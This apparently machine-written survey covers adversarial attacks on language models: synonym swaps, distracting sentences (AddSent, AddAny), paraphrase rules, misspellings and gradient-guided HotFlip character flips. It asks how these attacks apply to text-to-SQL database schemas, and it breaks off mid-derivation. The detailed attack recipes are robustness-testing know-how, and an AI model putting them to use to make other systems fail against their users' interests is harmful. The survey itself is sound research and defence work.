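# Character, word and sentence attacks on language models, and why they carry over poorly to database schemas

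## Adversarial text, text-to-SQL and the database schema

An adversarial example is an input edited so that a machine learning model errs, although the correct answer is still clear to a person. The idea comes from image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-workers changed the pixels of photographs too slightly for the eye to notice, and neural networks then mislabelled many of them. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), work on text began with *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017).

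A perturbation is the edit that turns the original input into the altered one, whether or not anyone chose it to fool a model. The victim model is the model under attack. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example, in which the victim model classifies film reviews as positive or negative and is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a line praising an actor's performance changes the model's output from positive to negative, with 100% confidence.

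Most of this research edits prose: reviews, news stories, encyclopedia paragraphs. Text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, take a second kind of input as well. Alongside the question they receive the schema, a description of the database that lists its tables, their columns and types, and the keys that link tables. People who maintain databases rename columns and add new ones as a business changes. Pi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation*, tested what such edits do to text-to-SQL systems, and argued that the established methods for attacking prose were "not readily applicable" to tables. Whether they were right depends on how those methods work and on what a schema is. (Prompts that get a chatbot past its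 safeguards are a different subject. The errors in question are mistakes on ordinary tasks.)

### Why a sentence is harder to edit than a photograph

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can nudge each number slightly. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) sets out the attacker's problem in its usual form: given a model f and an input x, find the altered input x′ that

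minimises ‖x − x′‖ while f(x′) ≠ f(x).

With pixels, both halves are easy. Subtracting one image from the other gives the distance. The gradient, a list of slopes for how the model's error grows as each pixel gets brighter or darker, gives the direction in which to move. Ian Goodfellow and co-workers turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, J is the loss, which measures how far the model's output on x is from the right label y, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. Every pixel shifts up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

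Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because letters and words are discrete. Neural networks convert words into vectors of real numbers, called embeddings, and an attacker can compute a gradient on those. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the shifted vector may not match any word in the vocabulary. The size of a change is also hard to measure. One can count the changed words, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, observe that two edits with the same count may have opposite effects, because one substitutes a near-synonym and the other a word of contrary meaning.

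Edits to text are also visible. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts "are never entirely indistinguishable". Researchers have therefore mostly stopped requiring that an edit be invisible and ask instead that it preserve the meaning, as *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) describes. This is hard to satisfy because a small edit can change what a text means. Deleting one "not" can reverse a review, whereas changing single pixels does not turn a picture of a cat into one of another animal. Jia and Liang compare a sentence in which Tesla moves to Chicago in 1880 with one in which Tadakatsu moves there in 1881. The two look much alike, but only the first is relevant to a question about Tesla. They distinguish oversensitive models, which change their answer when the meaning stays the same,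 as with "spotless", from overstable models, which treat sentences with different meanings as equivalent.

Strictly, an adversarial edit has to preserve the correct answer, and preserving meaning is a proxy for that. Morris and colleagues give an example where the proxy can fail. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense of a passage, but may change the right label if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English. Jia and Liang's definition covers such cases. Their adversary turns a paragraph, question and answer (p, q, a) into a new triple (p′, q′, a′), which is valid if a person would judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′. The new answer need not equal the original. This rarely matters for prose, because attackers usually choose edits that leave the answer unchanged, but it matters immediately for databases, because when a column is renamed, the correct query has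 to use the new name.

### The four parts of an attack

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks, each with its own code and often its own test data and victims, which made them hard to compare. TextAttack is a Python library that rebuilds sixteen of them from interchangeable parts. Every attack in it has a goal, a set of permitted edits, constraints meant to keep the meaning, and a search procedure. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* puts the same idea in symbols. Let F be the victim and x an input that F gets right. The attacker looks for an x′ such that

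G(F, x′) is true, and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are all true,

where G tests whether the attack has met its goal and each C is one constraint.

An attacker's goal depends on the task. Against a classifier, an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Against a translation system, the goal might be an output that shares no words with the original translation.

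The permitted edits are a rule for altering a text, such as replacing a word with one from a thesaurus or dropping a letter. Separate constraints determine whether the results make sense. Morris and colleagues sort these constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on semantics. "Shall I compares thee" breaks grammaticality. Scrambling half the letters breaks overlap, which limits how far the two strings may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar but breaks non-suspicion, because a reader would guess that somebody had tampered with the line.

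An attack program cannot ask a reader at every step whether an edit preserves the meaning, so it uses automatic checks. It may convert both sentences into vectors and require a small angle between them, use a part-of-speech tagger to reject a noun that replaces a verb, or cap the share of words that may change. These checks don't measure meaning itself, so an edit can pass them even if a human reader would object to it.

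An attack also needs a way to search through the possible replacements. If each word of a 20-word review had 50 possible replacements, there would be more than 10³⁴ versions of the review, far too many to try. A greedy search ranks the words by how much each affects the victim model's output, then replaces them one at a time in that order. Beam search keeps the best few candidates at each round and extends all of them. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the more successful ones.

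The parts of an attack are separable, so someone can keep one and replace another. Morris and colleagues point out that TextFooler, a word-replacement attack on classifiers, would work against a translation system if only its goal were changed. Adapting it to a database schema takes more changes, because the thesaurus and the part-of-speech tagger are both designed for sentences.

### Access and scores

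In a white-box attack the attacker can read the victim model's parameters and gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees only its outputs. Some black-box systems return a probability for every possible answer, and others return only the answer. The probabilities help a great deal because they show whether an edit has moved the model closer to an error even when the answer has not yet changed. An attacker without gradients can also train a substitute model on the victim's outputs, attack the substitute with white-box methods, and try the results on the victim. How well this works depends on transferability, the extent to which adversarial examples made against one model fool another.

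Three numbers describe the outcome of an attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of test items the model still gets right after the attacker edits them. Attack success rate is the share of items the model originally got right for which the attacker finds an edit that makes it fail. The share of words changed measures how heavily the attacker edited the text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, reports that BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5% under attack. The success rate was therefore (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or about 87%. The attack changed 16.7% of the words on average, or three to four words in a review of about 20.

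None of the three numbers measures whether the edits were fair. Low accuracy under attack may mean that the victim model is fragile, or that the constraints were loose enough to allow edits that changed the correct answer. Only a check with human readers can distinguish the two. Developers can also add the edited examples to the training data alongside the originals, a method called adversarial training, which aims to make the model resist such edits.

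### The tasks

In text classification, a model assigns a label to a text. The usual test sets cover news topics, fake news, and positive and negative reviews of films or businesses.

In textual entailment, a model receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The best-known dataset, SNLI, contains 570,000 sentence pairs derived from image captions.

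Work on question answering over a paragraph mostly uses SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with a paragraph, and the answer is a stretch of words in it. The score is F1, which gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps the correct one.

Text-to-SQL differs from all three in its output. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, write the task as

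Q̂ = argmax Pr(Q | q, S),

that is, choose the query Q that is most probable given the question q and the schema S. The main older benchmarks are WikiSQL, with 80,654 questions that each concern a single table, and Spider, with 10,181 questions over 200 databases of several tables each. Spider tests a model on databases absent from its training data, so the model cannot learn the column names in advance. BIRD, newer and harder, has 95 databases holding 33.4 gigabytes of data. The strongest published test result that Dave and colleagues found on BIRD was 81.67%.

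### A student table

A table holds records in rows, and each column holds one attribute of those records. Pi and colleagues use a small table named Student. Sorted by name and then by semester, it looks like this:

| Student Name | Citizenship | Score | Semester |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Country X | 92 | Fall |
| A | Country X | 89 | Spring |
| B | Country Y | 85 | Fall |
| B | Country Y | 90 | Spring |
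| C | Country Z | 97 | Spring |

(In their drawing of the original table the row with the score of 89 has no semester. Their edited copies have "Spring" there.) The question is "List names and citizenships of students who achieved top 3 scores", and the query that answers it, with quotation marks added around the two-word column name, is:

```sql
SELECT "Student Name", Citizenship
FROM Student
ORDER BY Score DESC
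LIMIT 3
```

SELECT names the columns to return and FROM names the table. ORDER BY with DESC sorts the rows from the highest score down, and LIMIT 3 keeps the top three. The result is C from Country Z, A from Country X and B from Country Y. The gold SQL is the reference query that a benchmark's makers count as correct for a question.

Larger databases spread their records over several tables and connect them with keys. A primary key is a column, or a combination of columns, whose value is different in every row. Student Name cannot be a primary key because A and B each appear twice, but name and semester together can. A foreign key is a column whose values refer to rows in another table. Dave and colleagues describe an Orders table in which order_id is unique to each order and customer_id refers to a customer. To list orders with customers' names, a query has to join Orders to the customer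 table on customer_id.

Before a system can write the SQL, it must decide which tables and columns the words of the question refer to, a step called schema linking. In the student example, "names" goes to Student Name, "citizenships" to Citizenship, "scores" to Score and "students" to the table itself, while Semester goes unused. Links are often less obvious than these. If a database has tables for both actors and directors, "name" might refer to either an actor's name or a director's. Every link in the student example joins two words with nearly the same spelling, so a system that merely compared strings would do as well on it as one that understood the words.

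### When is a query correct?

Two common ways to score a query against the gold SQL err in opposite directions. Exact match compares the form of the two queries. The crudest version compares them as strings, so a query with its conditions in a different order counts as wrong. The version in *Spider* (2018) compares the queries clause by clause, treats the contents of each clause as an unordered set, and ignores constant values. Even this version can reject a correct query. For example, a query that selects the three best rows in an inner query and then the two columns in an outer one answers the student question correctly, but fails because its clauses differ from those in the gold SQL.

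Execution accuracy runs both queries on the database and compares what they return. This accepts any correct phrasing of the query, but it can also accept a wrong query that happens to return the right rows. For example, a system might answer the student question with a query for everyone who scored 90 or more, sorted by score. On the five rows above, this returns C, A and B in that order, as the gold SQL does. If a student with a score of 91 were added, the results would differ. Test-suite accuracy makes such false matches less likely by running each query on several databases with the same schema but different rows. It counts a query as correct only if its results match those of the gold SQL on all of them.

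Both older measures, exact match and execution accuracy, remain in use. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) reports both on 1,034 Spider questions and treats execution accuracy as usually the more faithful estimate. Pi and colleagues used only exact match, so some of the errors they counted may have been correct queries written differently from the gold SQL. The gold SQL can also be wrong. Dave and colleagues cite expert audits that found annotation errors in more than half of the examined items in two current benchmarks, enough to change rankings.

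### Three families, and carrying them over

Attacks on text fall into three families according to what they edit. Sentence-level attacks add a distracting sentence to the input or paraphrase an existing one. Word-level attacks replace words, usually with synonyms, or delete them. Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters inside words.

Carrying over a method means using it on another kind of input, such as applying a synonym-replacement attack designed for film reviews to column names. This differs from transferability, which is whether an adversarial example made to fool one model also fools another.

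Word substitutions are harder to carry over to schemas because the difference between semantic equivalence and semantic association often matters less in prose. Two expressions are semantically equivalent when they mean the same in their context, as "citizenship" and "nationality" do in the student table. They are semantically associated when they are related but differ in meaning, as "sales" and "profits" do. Replacing "actor" with "director" in a film review changes the meaning, but the review stays as favourable as it was, so its label still holds. In a company's accounts, a column of profits holds different numbers from a column of sales, so a query that reads the wrong one returns the wrong answer.

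## 2017 to 2018: distracting sentences and paraphrases

Rewording the input without changing its meaning is the closest match in text to the attacks on images, and it tests for oversensitivity. Jia and Liang decided against this approach in 2017 because no program could paraphrase reliably. If a paraphraser sometimes changes the right answer, the test can't distinguish the model's errors from the paraphraser's.

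"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" (Jia and Liang, 2017) tests for overstability, the failure to notice a change of meaning. The attacker adds one sentence s to the paragraph p without editing the existing text, so that (p, q, a) becomes (p + s, q, a), where q is the question and a is the answer. The original answer stays right as long as s does not contradict it. In one example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. The added sentence says that a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. Although this describes a different man and a different game, BiDAF, one of the strong question answering models of the day, switched its answer to Jeff Dean.

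The new sentence goes at the end of the paragraph because readers expect the topic at the beginning, and a sentence added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

### How AddSent writes its sentence

AddSent, the main attack, has four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate them with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The program first alters the question, so that the finished sentence will be about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that records such relations between words, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in a space of word vectors, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". If this step changes nothing, the attack returns the original item.

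The second step is to pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer by hand for each. In the ABC example, the right answer is a proper noun that the software does not label as a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park". In the third step, about 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

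Sentences built this way can be ungrammatical, so five crowdworkers correct each one, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. AddSent then tries every remaining version on the victim model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This black-box attack needs only a few queries. AddOneSent needs none, because it adds one of the approved sentences at random.

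AddAny ignores grammar and searches for any ten words that mislead the model when they follow the paragraph. The search starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever gives the lowest expected F1. Computing this expectation requires the model's probabilities for all possible answers. The F1 of the top answer alone would often stay the same from one word to the next, so the search couldn't tell which word was better. The program makes up to six passes, and if the first three fail, it starts four more random sequences alongside the first. The results are gibberish that repeats many of the question's words. A variant called AddCommon uses only the common words.

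### What the attacks did to models and to people

Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. They developed the attacks on four models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve published models that they had not used during development. The table gives mean F1 scores. For AddOneSent, the model means are averages of the scores they list for each model.

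| Paragraphs | Four models | All sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not run | not run |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not run | not run |

Every model lost a large part of its score, and the best result under AddSent was 46.6.

People lost 13.1 points under AddSent, but Jia and Liang attribute most of that drop to the way AddSent picks its examples, not to the added sentences being unfair. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of each item, and if five groups of people answered the same unedited question, one group would quite often get it wrong. Under AddOneSent, which gives people a single version, they lost 3.4 points. The wrong answers also suggest that the added sentences caused only some of the human errors. When an attack made a model fail, the model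 had taken its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. Only one could be read as answering the question (the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic"), and seven had small grammatical errors.

The models seem to have been matching words. In those 100 cases, the added sentence differed from the question by a name in 75, by an antonym in 33 and by a number or date in 17, with some overlap. The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to still answer correctly when four consecutive words from the question appeared in the original paragraph, which was true of 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word can make the added sentence look irrelevant.

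AddSent's examples also transferred well between models. Those chosen to fool the single Match-LSTM model lowered its score to 27.3 and left the other three models between 33.4 and 40.3. AddAny's word strings did not transfer well, lowering the same model's score to 7.6 but leaving the others between 54.1 and 60.9, so each string mostly exploited weaknesses specific to one model.

### Training on distractors

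Jia and Liang then tried adversarial training. They generated a raw AddSent sentence for each training example, without crowdworkers, and retrained BiDAF on both the original and altered examples. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for a model trained only on the original data. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject "Central Park" and the other fake answers used in training.

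In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tried to remove those two cues. Their method, AddSentDiverse, puts the distracting sentence at a random place in the paragraph, so a model can't identify it by its position. It also draws the fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type, so a fake place could be any city or country in the data. They trained a stronger model than BiDAF on a training set in which 20% of the examples were altered, and tested it on paragraphs with the distractor in different positions.

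| Training data | No distractor | Distractor last | Distractor first | Random place | First, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The model trained on AddSent did well only when the distractor appeared in the same position as in training. For the model trained on AddSentDiverse, the position hardly mattered, but its score on ordinary paragraphs was about one point lower. Wang and Bansal recovered most of that point by marking each word in the question or paragraph that had a synonym or antonym in the other, since ordinary word vectors tend to place antonyms close together. Without adversarial training, the marks raised the AddSent score only from 42.5 to 44.6, because SQuAD alone contains too few misleading sentences for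 a model to learn to use them.

About a third of the errors that remained under AddSent were answers taken from the distractor. Most of the others were on questions the model got wrong even without a distractor. All of the altered test sets used AddSent's method of changing a few words and adding a fake answer, so these scores don't measure how the model would handle distractors written another way.

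### Attacks by paraphrase

By 2018, machine translation was good enough to make the rewording test practical. Back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back, often changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, also controlled the sentence structure of their paraphrases. They took more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, each an original and its back-translation from Czech, and used a parser to label the grammatical form of each sentence. They then trained a network on these pairs to take a sentence and a target form and write a paraphrase in that form. The user supplies only a template, which is the top two levels of the parse tree. The template for "She drove home" is a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network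 fills in the rest of the tree. Some templates suit some sentences badly, so a filter discards paraphrases that share too few words with the original or whose sentence vectors are too far from the original's.

The attack generates paraphrases for ten templates and counts an item as broken if the victim model classified the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. For example, rewording the film review line "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" changed the classifier's prediction. The attack broke 41.8% of items on film reviews, compared with 20.2% for plain back-translation. On SICK, a set of short textual entailment problems, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%.

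Iyyer and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to label 100 of the adversarial examples from each method. The controlled paraphrases kept the original label in 77.1% of cases for the reviews and 77.7% for SICK. Nearly a quarter were therefore not valid adversarial examples, so the true break rates must be somewhat lower. The failures come from forcing a sentence into a form that doesn't fit it. For example, a remark about someone being an excellent burglar, rewritten as a question, became "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" Training on controlled paraphrases cut the break rate to 31.4% on reviews and 19.8% on SICK, with no loss of accuracy on the ordinary test sets, though the training and test paraphrases came from the same set of templates.

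Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, were after something a developer could act on. A list of individual failures is tedious to read, so they looked for simple replacement rules that break many predictions at once. Their score for how well a paraphrase x′ keeps the meaning of x is

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)),

where P(x′ | x) is the probability that translation into French and Portuguese and back turns x into x′. The division is needed because the raw probability depends on how many good paraphrases a sentence has. If there are many, they share the probability between them and each looks worse than it is. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers judge sample pairs, and set the cut-off for "equivalent" at the score that best separated the good pairs from the bad.

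Whenever a paraphrase changes the victim model's answer, the program turns the difference into candidate rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the candidates include "What" → "Which", "What color" → "Which color" and "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN". The program drops any rule that preserves meaning less than 90% of the time, such as "What" → "Which", because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" A greedy search then picks a small set of rules that together break as many different predictions as possible.

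Some of these rules make very small changes. Doubling the question mark flipped 3% of BiDAF's correct answers. When asked "How long is the Rhine?", the model answered 1,230 km, but with a second question mark it answered "more than 1,050,000". For a system that answers questions about pictures, four rules, including one that changed "color" to "colour", together flipped more than 10% of correct answers. Changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of a sentiment model's predictions on film reviews. Changing the tense does strictly change the meaning, but a review that calls Ray Charles legendary is favourable in either tense. In a question about dates, the same change could easily alter the answer.

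Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing wrote such rules by hand, then accepted or rejected the generated ones. Their own rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of sentiment predictions. The generated rules they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, and took less time to check than the handmade ones took to write. But even after a calibrated score and a 90% filter had been applied, the experts accepted on average only 8.7 of 20 generated rules for the picture questions and 17.3 of 20 for the reviews. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turns "What is on?" into a different question.

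Ribeiro and colleagues added examples made with the accepted rules to the training data and retrained. On correctly answered items that they altered with those rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for pictures and to 3.4% for reviews, and ordinary accuracy hardly moved. As with AddSent training, this fixes the faults that the developers already know about. (Researchers later reworded questions put to databases in much the same spirit.)

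A year later Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, argued that defences so far had treated one fault and ignored the other. Their explanation for both faults starts with word vectors. "America" and "Canada" have very similar vectors, so a model may answer a question about Canada's largest city with New York. "1790s" and "nineties of the 18th century" have quite different vectors, so the same model may fail to match them. They looked up such pairs in WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases of relations between words, and used the results to raise or lower the probability of each candidate answer. Vector similarity does not separate equivalent words from associated ones, and recognising a renamed column depends on the same distinction.

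### Distractors on later models

Large pretrained models scored higher than earlier models but were still misled by distracting sentences. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, found that BERT scored 91.4 on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs, 71.1 on AddOneSent and 61.0 on AddSent. The best 2017 model had scored only 46.6 on AddSent, but BERT still lost 30 points to the distractor, nearly as many as the 32 that model had lost. Yang and colleagues also trained BERT on small shifts to its word vectors, the text counterpart of slightly changing an image's pixels. This raised the AddSent score to 63.5, and they attribute most of the gain to the model getting better at SQuAD in general.

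Tests on current systems add whole documents as well as sentences, since chatbots and agents now take in search results, tool outputs and old conversations along with the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave models problems from 11 datasets, with and without irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, averaged 77.8 on the problems alone. It scored 70.8 with a random document added, 62.5 with a random chat history, and 48.0 with a "hard negative", which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the problem without helping to solve it.

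The drop varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. With the hard negative, Gemini's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining information from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. Lee and colleagues also averaged with a harmonic mean, which a few low scores can pull down. Still, the models they tested did worse as they reasoned more about a problem that contained distractors.

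Two studies from November 2026 help explain the variation, though both used fairly small open models. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, changed only the text around each problem. Adding extra problems did little harm in word problems and chains of linked facts, but more in analogy puzzles, where the model has to infer a hidden rule and each extra puzzle suggests another possible rule. Making the extra problems look more like the target hurt performance in mathematics and especially in analogies, but not in the chains of facts, where the names in the question identify the right chain. In 2017, successful distractors most commonly relied on a changed name, so models may have improved on this point.

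The other study, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), hid a four-step deduction among irrelevant rules. Most models' accuracy held steady with 32 irrelevant rules, and several models still scored 100% with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 rules.

So irrelevant text does the most damage when it offers a rival answer, as an extra column with a plausible name does in a database, but it can also do harm without one. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", which lowered a model's logit for "Berlin" (its score before conversion to a probability) by 1.1. The false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6, while "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it works as a demonstration of the task. In five older open models, they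 traced part of the harm to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Preventing about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks and did only limited harm when the added text was useful.

### Paraphrases on later models

Rewording now looks like a milder problem, at least when nobody chooses the wording to cause errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways, and recorded the worst drop among the three on each benchmark. The average drop was 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Most of the open models they tested lost less than one point. They warn that these results may make the models look more robust than they are, because a language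 model's paraphrase tends to be in standard, familiar prose and may be easier to read than the original. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) gives this some support. When people rewrote the questions, two open models that look up documents before answering lost accuracy consistently across three runs.

Romanou and colleagues also did not search for the most harmful paraphrase, as an attacker would. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a generator trained to do this. It rewords factual questions and succeeds only if a judge finds the new question equivalent and the target model answers it incorrectly. The generator was trained against a single small model, but its paraphrases also caused errors in larger ones. Stronger models were wrong less often on any one paraphrase, but across a set of paraphrases of the same question, they still failed on at least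 one often enough to matter.

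## 2017 to 2019: inserted, deleted and swapped characters

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) cites an experiment in which scrambling the middle letters of words slowed readers by only about 11%. Language models of the time did much worse, because they turned text into numbers by looking up words or parts of words in a list, and one wrong letter was enough to spoil the lookup.

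*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review in which "beautiful" has become "beuatiful". A model with a fixed vocabulary stores one vector for each word in that vocabulary and a single "unknown" vector for everything else. "Beuatiful" gets the unknown vector, so the model loses one of the most favourable words in the review and must classify the review using the other words.

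BERT and nearly all current language models use subword tokenization instead. Their vocabulary consists of common words and word fragments, which together can spell almost any string. "Beautiful" is common enough to be a single token, but the tokenizer splits "beuatiful" into something like "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful". The model then has to recover the word from fragments it has rarely seen in that order.

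Pruthi and colleagues found that misspellings hurt BERT, which uses subwords, more than a model that used whole words, even though subwords preserve part of a misspelled word. They let an attacker change one letter per review, trying every permitted edit until the answer flipped. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for the whole-word model and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT. With two edits, BERT scored 24.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT receives a different input for each misspelling of "beautiful", so the attacker can pick the most damaging one. A whole-word model treats all of them as the same input, which leaves the attacker little to choose from.

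### Typing errors in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk tested how well translation from French, German and Czech into English held up when many words contained errors, but they did not search for the most damaging edit. Two of their three systems worked from single characters and the third from subwords. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation.

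Their natural errors were mistakes people had made. They collected French errors from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, German ones from Wikipedia revisions and learners' writing, and Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They then replaced every word in the test sentences that had a recorded misspelling, about 40% of the words in French and German and 51% in Czech. For the synthetic errors, they swapped two neighbouring letters inside a word ("noise" to "nosie"), replaced a letter with one on an adjacent key ("noide"), or scrambled the middle of the word or all of it ("iones").

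All the systems translated the altered text badly. On German, the best system's BLEU score fell from 34.8 to 14.0 with natural errors and to 9.3 with swaps. The subword system fell from 34.2 to 0.6 when each word had one mistyped letter. The synthetic rules altered nearly every word and the natural errors fewer than half, so these figures do not show that synthetic errors are harder than natural ones. Full scrambling is also an extreme case, which Belinkov and Bisk included for completeness.

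They then trained one of the character-based systems on text containing errors. The table shows its BLEU scores for French.

| Errors in training | No errors | Swaps | Full scramble | Wrong keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swaps | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Wrong keys | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
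| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scramble and wrong keys | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| All three kinds | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of error nearly eliminated the harm from that kind but helped little with the others. However, a system trained on full scrambles could also handle swaps, which are mild scrambles. Training on synthetic noise did not prepare the system for human errors. When Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors, they found that 34% came from the sound of the word (such as "Tud" for "Tut") and 32% were missing letters. Their rules for synthetic noise produced neither kind. Training on natural errors probably worked well partly because of repetition, since the training and test misspellings came from the same lists.

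Another approach built resistance to scrambling into the model by representing each word as the average of its letters' vectors, so the order of the letters does not matter. But this model scored only 34.3 on clean French, about eight points below the ordinary one, and 4.3 on French with wrong-key typos.

A later paper, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), reported more encouraging results from a mix of four kinds of synthetic noise, including inserted letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had not tried. Training on this mix recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to natural errors, and changed the scores on clean text by less than one point. On MTNT, a test set of informal writing from the internet, it made no significant difference.

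### HotFlip: choosing the letter by gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the victim model's gradients to look for the most harmful edit. It gets around the discreteness of text by working on the model's raw input, where each character is a one-hot vector. This vector has one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character that is present and 0 for all the others.

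Changing character a to character b at position j of word i then means adding a vector v that has −1 in the entry for a, +1 in the entry for b and 0 everywhere else. For a small change v, calculus gives the approximation

J(x + v, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇ₓJ(x, y) · v,

where J is again the loss, x the text and y its correct label. Write g_ij(c) for the slope of the loss with respect to the entry for character c at that position. Since v has only two entries that aren't 0, the product on the right reduces to a subtraction:

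estimated rise in loss = g_ij(b) − g_ij(a).

The attacker calculates this for every position and every possible new character, and takes the largest value. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give all the slopes. Without them, the attacker would have to run the model on every possible flip, and a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800. The estimate is rough because a slope describes very small steps, whereas a flip changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

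Insertions and deletions are chains of flips. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the "t" becomes "!" and the blank after it becomes "t". To turn "actor" into "actr", the "o" becomes "r" and the old "r" becomes a blank. The attacker adds up the differences along the chain, from the edited position k = j to the last position n that a word can fill:

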